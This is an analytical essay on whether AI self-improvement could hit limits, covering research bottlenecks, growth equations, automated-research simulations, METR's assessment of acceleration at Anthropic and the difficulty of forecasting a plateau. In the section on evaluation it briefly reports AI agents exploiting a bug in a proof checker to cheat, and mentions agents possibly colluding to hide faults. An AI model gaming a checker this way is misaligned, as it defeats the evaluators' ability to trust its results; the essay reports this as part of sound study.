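Kording and Marinescu assume that the inputs are complements, based on estimates of how machines and labour combine in manufacturing. Those estimates are a doubtful guide to programming. Software needs chips and electricity, but a finished program can run on a billion phones at almost no extra cost per copy. Better code can also replace hardware, since doubling a program's speed lets one computer do the work of two. Kording and Marinescu themselves note that patents in computing have become more innovative since the 1980s, although research productivity has fallen in many other fields.

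The argument does apply to software that controls physical things. Even with a perfect route planner, vans can't deliver more parcels than they can carry. And once a program uses the minimum possible number of steps, only more or faster hardware can speed it up.

Most programming has to be combined with human work, which is the scarcer input. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links, because total output stays finite even if the output of every other task is unlimited. In their model, which they describe as very preliminary, faster automation raises output by only 4% by 2040.

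However, their history of the US economy shows that weak links are not permanent. They calculate that if no further tasks had been automated after 1950, private business would have lost nearly all its productivity growth up to 2023. Growth continued because machines kept taking over tasks that had held production back. Coey (2026) writes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that economists expect less from AI largely because they see bottlenecks as serious constraints. For programming, the disagreement is about whether AI can also take over specification, testing and review.

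### When nobody can tell which program is better

An AI can improve through training or search only if someone or something can tell better work from worse. Genewein and colleagues warn that this gets harder once AI surpasses people, because there is no human solution to compare its work with and people can't judge it fast enough. They call this the evaluation problem.

Suppose an AI proposes changes to the design of a large program. Half of them make it 1% better, half make it 1% worse, and a judge accepts those that look like improvements. If the judge is right 90% of the time, each proposal adds 0.4% on average. If the judge is right 60% of the time, it adds 0.1%, and if the judge is only guessing, it adds nothing. The AI may still be producing better designs, but the judge can't tell them from the worse ones.

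Judging work is often easier than doing it. A beginner can see who won a chess game, and anyone can time two programs on the same inputs without understanding either. Security flaws are also easy to confirm, because an attack either works or doesn't. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI project that found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that could give an ordinary user full control of a computer. Showing that no flaws remain is much harder.

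A computer can check a formal proof that a program meets its specification, even if no person understands the program. People then only have to judge the specification, which is usually shorter than the program, but they can get that wrong too. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes the problem. Nobody knows how to write a similar specification for an app that is pleasant to use.

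Where no proof is possible, a second AI can look for faults and a person can check what it finds. Someone who could never find a bug in a million lines of code may still confirm it in a minute by running the input that triggers it. This works only if the second AI doesn't miss or hide the same faults. In the experiment where AI agents exploited a bug in a proof checker, other agents objected to the cheating without being told to and tried to alert the organisers, but had no means of stopping it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that such warnings could help if people set up a way to act on them and made it hard for the agents to collude.

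They also suggest scoring AI on open-ended goals, such as scientific progress, which have no obvious maximum. For software, one such score could be how many people still use a program after a year, but each score would take a year to obtain. METR's researchers judged AI-written test designs themselves, which is quicker but depends on human judgement.

### Which limits a superintelligence could remove

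In the example of a product that takes 100 days, suppose the 60 days not spent on coding are divided as follows. The second column of figures is a guess at what a superintelligence might achieve:

| Step | Days now | Days with a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 | 0 |
| Settling what the customer wants | 15 | 2 |
| Testing pages on visitors | 15 | 15 |
| Testing hardware as it ages | 10 | 8 |
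| Review | 20 | 0 to 20 |
| Total | 100 | 25 to 45 |

The company would ship 2.2 times faster if people kept reviewing everything as they do now, and four times faster if they trusted automated checks completely. The amount of review is partly a choice. A superintelligence could make review easier with proofs and clear explanations, but a company or a government could still require a person to approve every change. The superintelligence could not remove the 15 days of waiting for visitors unless the company launched without the test.

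These limits matter least when a program has no outside users and a computer can score the result. For example, an AI that speeds up its developer's own training software doesn't have to wait for customers, and it can check its work by timing the software. It still needs scarce chips for larger experiments.

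## How long it could take to reach a limit

AI may reach a limit soonest in improving its developer's own training software, because outsiders cause few delays there. The time this takes is the distance to the limit divided by the speed of progress. That speed can change because AI now does part of the research, and a small change in speed can affect the time more than a large error in the estimated distance.

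### One distance at different speeds

An earlier version of Forethought's rough estimate put the limit on software efficiency 13 orders of magnitude above the present level, or about 43 doublings. If efficiency triples every year, it doubles every 7.6 months, and 43 doublings take 27 years.

The answer changes greatly if the doubling time drifts by a tenth at each step:

| Time for each doubling | Length of the 43rd doubling | Total time |
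|---|---|---|
| Always 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 27 years |
| 10% less than the last | 3 days | about 6 years |
| 10% less than the last, but at least a month | 1 month | about 7.5 years |
| 10% more than the last | 35 years | about 375 years |

The one-month minimum adds little because it doesn't affect the first 20 doublings, which already take five and a half years.

Forethought estimated that the limit is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude away. If every doubling takes the same amount of time, reaching it would take 19 to 36 years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it would take 6.0 to 6.3 years, so the distance hardly matters. If each takes 10% more, it would take about 100 to 1,400 years.

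### How fast hardware and software improve

At the growth rates from Genewein and colleagues, cheaper computing (1.5-fold a year) and higher spending (2.5-fold a year) together multiply computing power by 3.75 a year. Forethought estimates that better chip technology could increase computing power by about 6 orders of magnitude, which would take 34 years at 1.5-fold a year. Making more chips could increase it by another 5 orders, which would take less than 13 years at 2.5-fold a year.

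The rate for software is the least certain. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, analysed language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is close to a threefold gain a year. At the sixfold annual rate that Genewein and colleagues also cite, the 13 orders of magnitude would take 17 years.

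Davidson and Houlden of Forethought assume that software doubles every three months, or 16-fold a year, which would cut the time to 11 years. They count data, fine-tuning and the tools around a model as software, which may explain the faster rate. But the 16-fold figure is hard to reconcile with the same paper's figure of a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute from hardware and software combined. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

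Researchers also disagree about what the progress consists of. Hans Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain between 2012 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data. Both changes help large training runs much more than small ones. If that is typical, software has improved quickly partly because hardware grew, and it would improve more slowly on a fixed stock of chips. Some gains can also be made only once, such as correcting the balance between size and data or, in Tadepalli's example, removing duplicated text from training data.

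A new method can make AI ability jump. On the three measures where Epoch AI found acceleration, separate trends for reasoning models and other models best described progress since 2023. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The jump brings any limit closer once, and the faster improvement then reduces the time each later gain takes. Several other curves also fitted each measure well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

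### How money and electricity limit hardware

Spending on hardware cannot grow 2.5-fold a year for long. If developers spent $500 billion this year, after six years of such growth they would be spending $122 trillion a year, roughly the output of the world economy.

Revenue can pay for some of the growth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of 8-fold a year in the part of 2026 he had data for. This is faster than 2.5-fold a year, but revenue growth must also slow before revenue reaches the size of the economy. Investors and lenders must cover whatever revenue does not, and they may lose confidence long before AI reaches a technical limit.

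Electricity supply would limit growth on a similar timescale. If computing power grows 3.75-fold a year and chips do 1.5 times as many calculations per joule each year, AI's electricity use grows 2.5-fold a year. AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025, so at that rate it would need as much as the entire 2025 supply in six to eight years. Growth would have to slow well before then, because new power stations and grid connections take years to build.

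If spending stopped growing, hardware capacity would grow only as fast as chips improve. Effective compute would then grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold, even if software kept improving at the same rate. Software progress might also slow, because developers test their ideas on the same chips.

### The growth equation

Most models of self-improving AI start from one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

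A is the efficiency of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the starting speed. The exponent r determines how the speed changes as the software gets better. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before:

| r | Time for each doubling | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twice as long as the last | Linear |
| 0.86 | 10% longer | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | The same | Exponential |
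| 1.15 | 10% shorter | Infinite at a finite date |
| 2 | Half as long | Infinite at a finite date |

In the example of 43 doublings, then, the difference between 6 years and 375 is a difference between exponents of 1.15 and 0.86.

Ord shows how economists arrive at r. They begin with a formula that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- L is the amount of research labour, and δ is its productivity.
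- λ is at most 1. It is lower when researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work.
- β is above zero. It measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology improves.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run, so L is proportional to A. Substituting this into Jones's formula gives r = 1 + λ − β. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, meaning the extra researchers more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

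If the number of researchers stayed fixed, progress would soon slow. With β at 0.5, each doubling would take 41% longer than the last, and 43 doublings would take 4.5 million years. Completing them at a steady pace in 27 years therefore requires research effort to keep growing.

Ord points out that this model covers growing efficiency, so AIs become more numerous but not more intelligent. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

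### How to estimate the returns to research

Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β, the return to research, from the growth rates of research effort and software efficiency. If effort grows 2.5-fold a year while efficiency grows threefold, each doubling of effort brings ln 3 / ln 2.5 ≈ 1.2 doublings of efficiency. Forethought also calls this ratio r, but it is different from the exponent in the growth equation. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the return is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. Whenever one is above 1, so is the other, so either can be used to tell whether progress would speed up.

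The estimate depends on the growth rates used to calculate it. If research effort had grown fourfold instead, the return would be 0.8 and progress would slow. If software had improved 16-fold a year, as Davidson and Houlden assume, with effort still growing 2.5-fold, the return would be 3. It is also unclear what to count as effort, and the choice matters because staff, experiments and AI assistance have grown at different rates.

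It is well documented that ideas get harder to find, but this stops progress from accelerating only when the added difficulty outweighs the growth of the research workforce. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet over roughly 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, a return of around five doublings in transistors for each doubling of effort. If AI software had the same return and AI did the research, progress would speed up sharply.

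### Why the time between generations matters

If the exponent is above 1, the growth equation reaches infinity on a definite date. In the example where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 6.3 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and most researchers take it as a sign that the equation stops being accurate before then.

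He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity, as in the equation dA/dt = A × log A. Its doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum has no upper limit. Yet if the first doubling took 7.6 months, 43 doublings would take only 2.7 years, less than half as long as in the series that reaches infinity. Knowing whether an equation reaches infinity therefore helps little in predicting when AI will reach a finite limit.

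Ord's main correction concerns generation time, the time an AI system takes to produce its improved successor. If every generation takes at least a month, ten years contain at most 120 generations. Each improves AI by a finite amount, so the total improvement is finite, however large each one is. Infinite growth by some date requires infinitely many generations before then, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero. If it shrinks fast enough, even small gains are enough. Generations that take six months, three months, six weeks and so on would all finish within a year, and if each improved AI by the same small amount, the total improvement would have no limit.

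In practice, generation time cannot shrink to zero, because someone or something has to design, train and test each new system. Pretraining alone seems to have taken about six months for GPT-6 Astra. Better software could shorten that a great deal, but longer training runs produce better models, which gives developers a reason to keep them long.

Ord therefore expects that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end when the generation time cannot get any shorter. If each generation then improves on the last by the same factor, growth becomes exponential and later levels off as AI approaches its limit. This makes an exponential phase followed by a plateau more likely than growth towards infinity. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while if the factor kept rising.

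The minimum time for a doubling affects the forecast mainly if it is long. Raising it from one month to three lengthens the example from 7.5 years to about 12. But a generation can include several doublings, so a three-month generation time does not by itself prevent a doubling every month.

### A simulation of AI that improves its own software

Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when AI has just taken over all research at one company. They suppose that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and that each system thinks 30 times as fast as a human, which gives 900 times as much research labour. They also assume that the stock of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to understand the results or check that they are safe.

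They then draw three numbers at random, many times over:

- **The initial speed-up.** Software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- **The return to research.** It lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **The distance to the limit.** Software can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

In about 60% of the simulations, AI makes at least three years' worth of progress within one year, and in about 20% it makes ten years' worth. A year's worth means a year of recent progress from hardware and software combined. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so software alone has to make six years of software progress to equal three years of combined progress.

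Estimates of the initial speed-up rest largely on opinion. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated that such a workforce would make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. When they judged each source of speed-up separately, the mean rose to 14.

The return to research has less effect than one might expect. Davidson and Houlden lower it by an equal amount at every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit. If it starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 once AI has covered a sixth of the distance, and progress then slows. The following figures come from applying their formula to a speed-up of 8 and a limit 36 doublings away, which is close to the middle of their range. The calculation also assumes that having twice as many researchers makes progress 23% faster.

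| Time since AI took over the research | Doublings completed, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 16 |
| 1 year | 23 |
| 2 years | 27 |
| 10 years | 31 |

The first doubling takes 11 days and the fastest takes ten, so nearly all the extra speed comes from the initial jump. The 23 doublings in the first year equal almost six years of recent software progress. After ten years, AI is still a factor of about 30 short of the limit, and the last doubling alone would take thousands of years. The shape of the slowdown follows from a formula Davidson and Houlden chose for convenience, but it illustrates that AI could get most of the way to the limit quickly and still never reach it.

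They consider 30 years of progress in one year implausible without a new kind of AI, because it would take efficiency gains of about 30 orders of magnitude. Holding the number of chips fixed lowers their estimates of how fast AI could progress, while leaving out pauses and approvals raises them.

### Whether experiments become the bottleneck

Researchers usually need many chips to test an idea for better training. If AI multiplies the number of researchers by 900 and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has one nine-hundredth as much computing power as before.

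How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Davidson and Houlden combine the two in a formula that allows a moderate amount of substitution:

research = labour^α × computing power^(1 − α)

With α at one half, 900 times the labour produces 30 times the research. If labour and experiments are complements, as intelligence and machines were in Kording and Marinescu's example, the same increase in labour less than doubles the research. The initial speed-up in the simulation would then mostly disappear.

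The forecasting project AI 2027 interviewed AI researchers, and their answers point towards substitution. The researchers thought that with a tenth of the computing power they would work only 40% more slowly. AI 2027 combined this estimate with other assumptions to get a 21-fold speed-up in software progress from a workforce like the one in the simulation. But people find it hard to judge how they would work under conditions far outside their experience, such as a 900-fold cut.

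The data are ambiguous too. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how AI companies had divided their budgets between staff and computing power. The two were good substitutes in one analysis but complements in another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that self-sustaining progress would last for more than one order of magnitude, which is only three of the 43 doublings.

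An AI could learn more from each chip-hour by choosing better experiments, running smaller ones and making fewer mistakes. This would help until the remaining questions could only be answered at full scale. Gundlach's finding suggests there may be many such questions, since the most valuable ideas of the past decade showed much of their value only in large models.

### Why more AI researchers may not replace better ones

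Jones's formula treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that if this were right, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's October 2026 model therefore separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

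Neither automation nor computing power is enough by itself. If AI could do half of all research tasks and had unlimited computing power, people would concentrate on the other half, but they would still limit the total. With the degree of substitution between tasks that Tadepalli uses, research would rise only about sixfold. If AI could do every task, but the chips could run only ten times as much AI labour as the human staff provides, research would rise at most 11-fold.

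Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns on both kinds are above 1. Tadepalli estimates the return on capability from METR's time horizons and the return on efficiency from earlier studies:

| Kind of progress | Estimated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of his simulations, and progress keeps accelerating in 49% of them. Whether it does depends mostly on the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ tenfold. Progress keeps accelerating in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for that rate, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

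The 49% would be lower if the model accounted for shortages of chips for experiments or training. In the model, computing power is used only to run AI researchers, so these shortages cannot stop progress. The capability estimate may also be too high if time horizons overstate what AI can do in real research, as the results from OpenAI's offices suggest.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, provides evidence from inside a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on test results, staff and computing power.

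METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's benchmark index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same index give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

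METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might change soon.

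The finding most relevant to limits, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that there were no observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of specific bottlenecks. The finding also covers only about the next year. A year of faster progress could be part of a continuing acceleration or a one-off gain from handing routine work to AI.

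### How much AI must have helped to double the pace

Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling researchers' output, and Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is a METR researcher but took no part in the assessment.

Cotra's argument starts from the point that software is only one source of progress. At the growth rates given by Genewein and colleagues, effective compute normally rises 11.25-fold a year, the product of a 3.75-fold gain from hardware and a threefold gain from software. To make two years of progress in one while hardware grows at its usual rate, software has to improve 34-fold instead of threefold. That is 3.2 times as many doublings a year. She uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

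Research labour is in turn only one ingredient of software progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in the formula with α at one half, doubling the speed takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra arrives at roughly ten times the labour, and staff at Anthropic informally estimate their own gain at 12 times. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, since both figures are rough and hers would change if experiments mattered more or less than labour.

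If software everywhere improved at a constant rate of 34-fold a year, the 13 orders of magnitude would take 8.5 years instead of 27. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the data, which come from one company and from benchmarks on tasks that a computer can mark.

### Whether the acceleration will feed on itself

Progress can speed up without continuing to accelerate. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers what we can learn from the assessment about each of three links in the loop.

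The link from better AI to more research labour now seems much stronger to him. Two years of improvement in test scores produced far more useful labour than he had expected.

He has changed his mind only slightly about whether more labour leads to more research when computing power is scarce. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. This doesn't test the more moderate view that scarce chips would cap progress at several times today's pace, because nobody has reached that pace yet. Ideas that work only at a larger scale could also slow software progress.

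The last link is from research to better AI, where Davidson sees a trade-off between how much labour AI added and how well research pays off. If AI added little labour, and neither hiring nor experiments sped up, then research must pay off better than people thought to explain the faster progress. That would make future acceleration more likely.

Overall, he thinks the assessment is real evidence that progress is accelerating, but that it could still go either way. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026, so they now expect AI to automate AI research much sooner. A surprise that large is a good reason to distrust the old forecast,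 but it doesn't show which part of the model was wrong, and they had not found a definite answer.

Davidson adds that AI progress would become much faster after full automation even if it never accelerated again. In the example of 43 doublings, a lasting eightfold speed-up would cut the time from 27 years to 3.4, as long as the growing AI workforce exactly offset the increasing difficulty of the research.

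## Why the start of a slowdown is hard to forecast

Forecasting when AI progress will slow requires knowing how fast it is moving and how far away its limit is. The early part of a growth curve contains almost no information about where it will end, so progress that is about to level off can look the same today as progress that will continue for many years.

### Two curves that begin alike

Suppose an AI's ability follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve of growth towards a ceiling. Its growth rate at any moment is:

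growth rate = r × (1 − x/K)

Here x is the current level of ability, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate far below the ceiling. Suppose two AIs start at level 1 with the same r, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other has a ceiling of 10,000. At level 5, the first is growing at 95% of r and the second at 99.95%.

The table measures time in doubling times, where one doubling time is how long ability would take to double if there were no ceiling.

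| Doubling times since the start | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 91 |

A logistic curve falls below an exponential by roughly the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. With measurements accurate to 10%, a forecaster could notice the shortfall when the curve reached about a tenth of its ceiling. METR's time horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so the shortfall would stand out only about halfway to the ceiling, when the growth rate had already fallen by half.

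More tasks would help, but the number required is impractical. When the AI with the low ceiling reaches level 5, the other is at 5.2, a difference of 4%. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, METR would need about 66,000 tasks instead of 228 to make the error as small as that difference. Waiting is much more practical, because after five more doubling times the two AIs differ by more than a factor of two.

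Waiting also uses up most of the warning time. METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double every 3.6 months. If ability grows at that rate at first and follows a logistic curve, it rises from 10% of its ceiling to 50% in 11 months and to 90% in another 11.

However, a large error in estimating the ceiling can lead to a fairly small error in the forecast date. At the same pace, raising the ceiling a hundredfold delays the slowdown by only two years.

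### How a small error changes the estimated ceiling

The comparison above assumes that the forecaster knows r. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate both r and the ceiling from the same data, which makes the ceiling even less certain. Suppose a test gives an AI's ability as 1 in the first year and 4 in the second. The ceiling then depends on the third year's result:

| Third result | Ceiling of the curve through all three results |
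|---|---|
| 12 | 28 |
| 14 | 64 |
| 15 | 136 |
| 15.5 | 280 |
| 16 | None (exponential growth) |
| 16.5 | None (infinite about two years later) |

All these results are within 25% of 16, yet they imply anything from an early plateau to infinite growth. METR cites this sensitivity as a reason not to fit a logistic curve to time horizons. It has seen no slowdown, so its data would cover only the left side of such a curve, where small differences lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

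Measurement errors can also make progress appear to slow when it hasn't. Suppose time horizons double every 3.6 months and a new model comes out every 2.5 months. If each estimate has an independent error and falls within a factor of two of the true value 95% of the time, the newer model will appear worse than the older one about one time in six, even though ability never stops growing.

### Scaling laws that break and methods that overlap

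A logistic curve bends gradually, but real progress can change pace with less warning. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws have predicted performance well over limited ranges, but that simple ones sometimes break down. Suppose an AI now fails 30% of the time, and each tenfold increase in computing power cuts its failure rate by a third until some unknown point, after which each cuts it by only a tenth. After two more tenfold increases, the AI would fail 13% of the time if the first pattern held and 24% if the break came immediately, but the data available now would fit both forecasts equally well.

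In 2022, Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for how AI performance changes with scale, which joins several power laws at points called breaks. The formula fits many past results better than a single power law, but it can't reliably predict a sharp break from data collected well before the break. Progress can also speed up after a break, so a break alone isn't evidence of a ceiling.

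New methods can hide a plateau. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, points out that the first half of an S-curve looks like exponential growth and suggests that AI might follow a series of S-curves. For example, the developers of the AI with a ceiling of 100 might add a new method after two doubling times, starting at level 1 with a ceiling of 10,000. Between the eighth and tenth doubling times, the old method would improve by only 26%, but the total of the two would grow 2.5-fold. Someone who saw only the total would notice a mild slowdown and might never learn that the old method had almost stopped improving.

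The same essay predicted that generative AI would level off well short of superhuman general intelligence, and that rapid progress would resume only when developers found ways to add abilities such as memory and iterative exploration. Developers have since built models that reason at length and agents that try something, look at the result and revise it, but these still rely on language models. The forecast is hard to grade because whether these systems extend the old approach or begin a new one depends on how different a method must be to count as new.

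### When the test or the budget reaches its limit first

When a model nears the top of a test's range, its estimated time horizon depends more on the few hard tasks left and on how analysts treat them. METR's (2026) January revision had 31 tasks longer than eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours was close to the top of the test's range. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to about seven hours.

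The formula is so sensitive to failures on easy tasks that removing them can lower a model's estimated horizon. In another check, METR altered the model's record so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to nine. A real improvement on easy tasks could therefore look like a loss of ability on hard ones.

METR also suspects that it overestimates the length of many of its longest tasks, because the longest estimates in any noisy set tend to have the largest upward errors. Correcting for this might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. The distortion is greatest for the newest models, the ones a forecaster would examine for signs of a slowdown.

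A shortage of money or chips can also look like a limit on AI's ability. If developers stopped increasing their spending, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold, which is 62% of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. If time horizons kept responding to effective compute as before, their doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to 5.8. Someone who fitted a logistic curve to time horizons by date would conclude that AI had already covered 38% of the distance to its ceiling, even though the slowdown occurred only because spending had stopped growing.

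Plotting ability against effective compute instead of dates would reveal this mistake. Outsiders often can't do that, because companies such as OpenAI don't publish the size of their models or training runs.

*My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, an essay by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025), describes how spaceflight once slowed in this way. NASA's share of US government spending rose tenfold in about three years, then fourfold in the next four. Anyone who extrapolated from those years could reasonably have expected a base on the Moon. Within another five years the share had halved, and it never recovered. The government no longer wanted to pay for such rapid progress, even though rockets had not reached a physical limit.

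### What happened to earlier forecasts

In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading AI companies were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from larger models. OpenAI released the model it was then developing as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Carlini judged it only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark, so the reports were largely right about the gains from larger pretraining runs. But reinforcement learning was already producing models that reasoned before answering, and the best time horizon METR measured doubled between February and April 2025. Many people had wrongly taken the reports to mean that AI as a whole had stalled.

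GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford called the model a small step for intelligence and contrasted such incremental releases with o3, whose test results had surprised people in December 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research lowered their estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. The researcher still expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years, somewhat faster than the long-run average.

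Even a doubling every 170 days was too slow. At that rate, GPT-5's horizon of 3.6 hours would have grown to about 18 hours by the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but METR put that model's horizon at about a working week, or 40 hours. The essay had considered an average doubling time of 96 days unlikely, but METR's figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is much closer to that than to 170 days.

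On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she did not take the exact number literally. She still retracted the forecast within weeks in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, mainly because AI had already come so far with ten months left in the year. Her new guess was more than 100 hours.

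METR's November estimate of about 40 hours falls between her January median and her correction. The median was probably too low and, with a month of the year left, the correction looks too high, but the estimate is too uncertain to be sure of either.

Cotra also gave a reason why time horizons might rise sharply without a similar rise in ability. A team can divide a month-long project among its members, though it can't usefully divide the debugging of a single fault. If an AI can reliably finish 80-hour tasks, copies of it might complete much longer projects by sharing the work. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

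In another forecast from February 2026, an analyst predicted the opposite, a slowdown. He or she expected the one-off boost from expanding reinforcement learning to run out, so that time horizons would return to doubling every seven months by about the end of 2026 or during 2027. The reasoning is plausible, and this could still happen by the end of 2027, but as of November METR still found a doubling time of 3.6 months.

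Optimistic forecasts have also been wrong, or nearly so. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The forecast looks right for some kinds of work, such as mathematics, where AI has since settled problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. But it looks too early for other work, such as research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of these in October 2026.

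A forecast can also be too slow on one measure and too fast on another. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, described AI taking over its own development during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the AI Futures Project had raised this estimate to 70–90%. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. But Naam found that the scenario implied AI agents could complete tasks more than 100 times longer than agents inside OpenAI and Google could reliably complete.

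Most forecasts since 2024 of an imminent slowdown have been wrong so far, and several forecasts of steady progress were too cautious. This record is only a weak reason to distrust the next claim of a plateau, because the forecasts all cover the same few years of growth and so are not many independent tests. The failed forecasts are also consistent with AI having a ceiling that it has not yet reached.

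### Why current timelines differ by decades

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, about AI in April and May 2026. It published the answers in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The dates below sit beside the AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November, which assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down:

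| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| Superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

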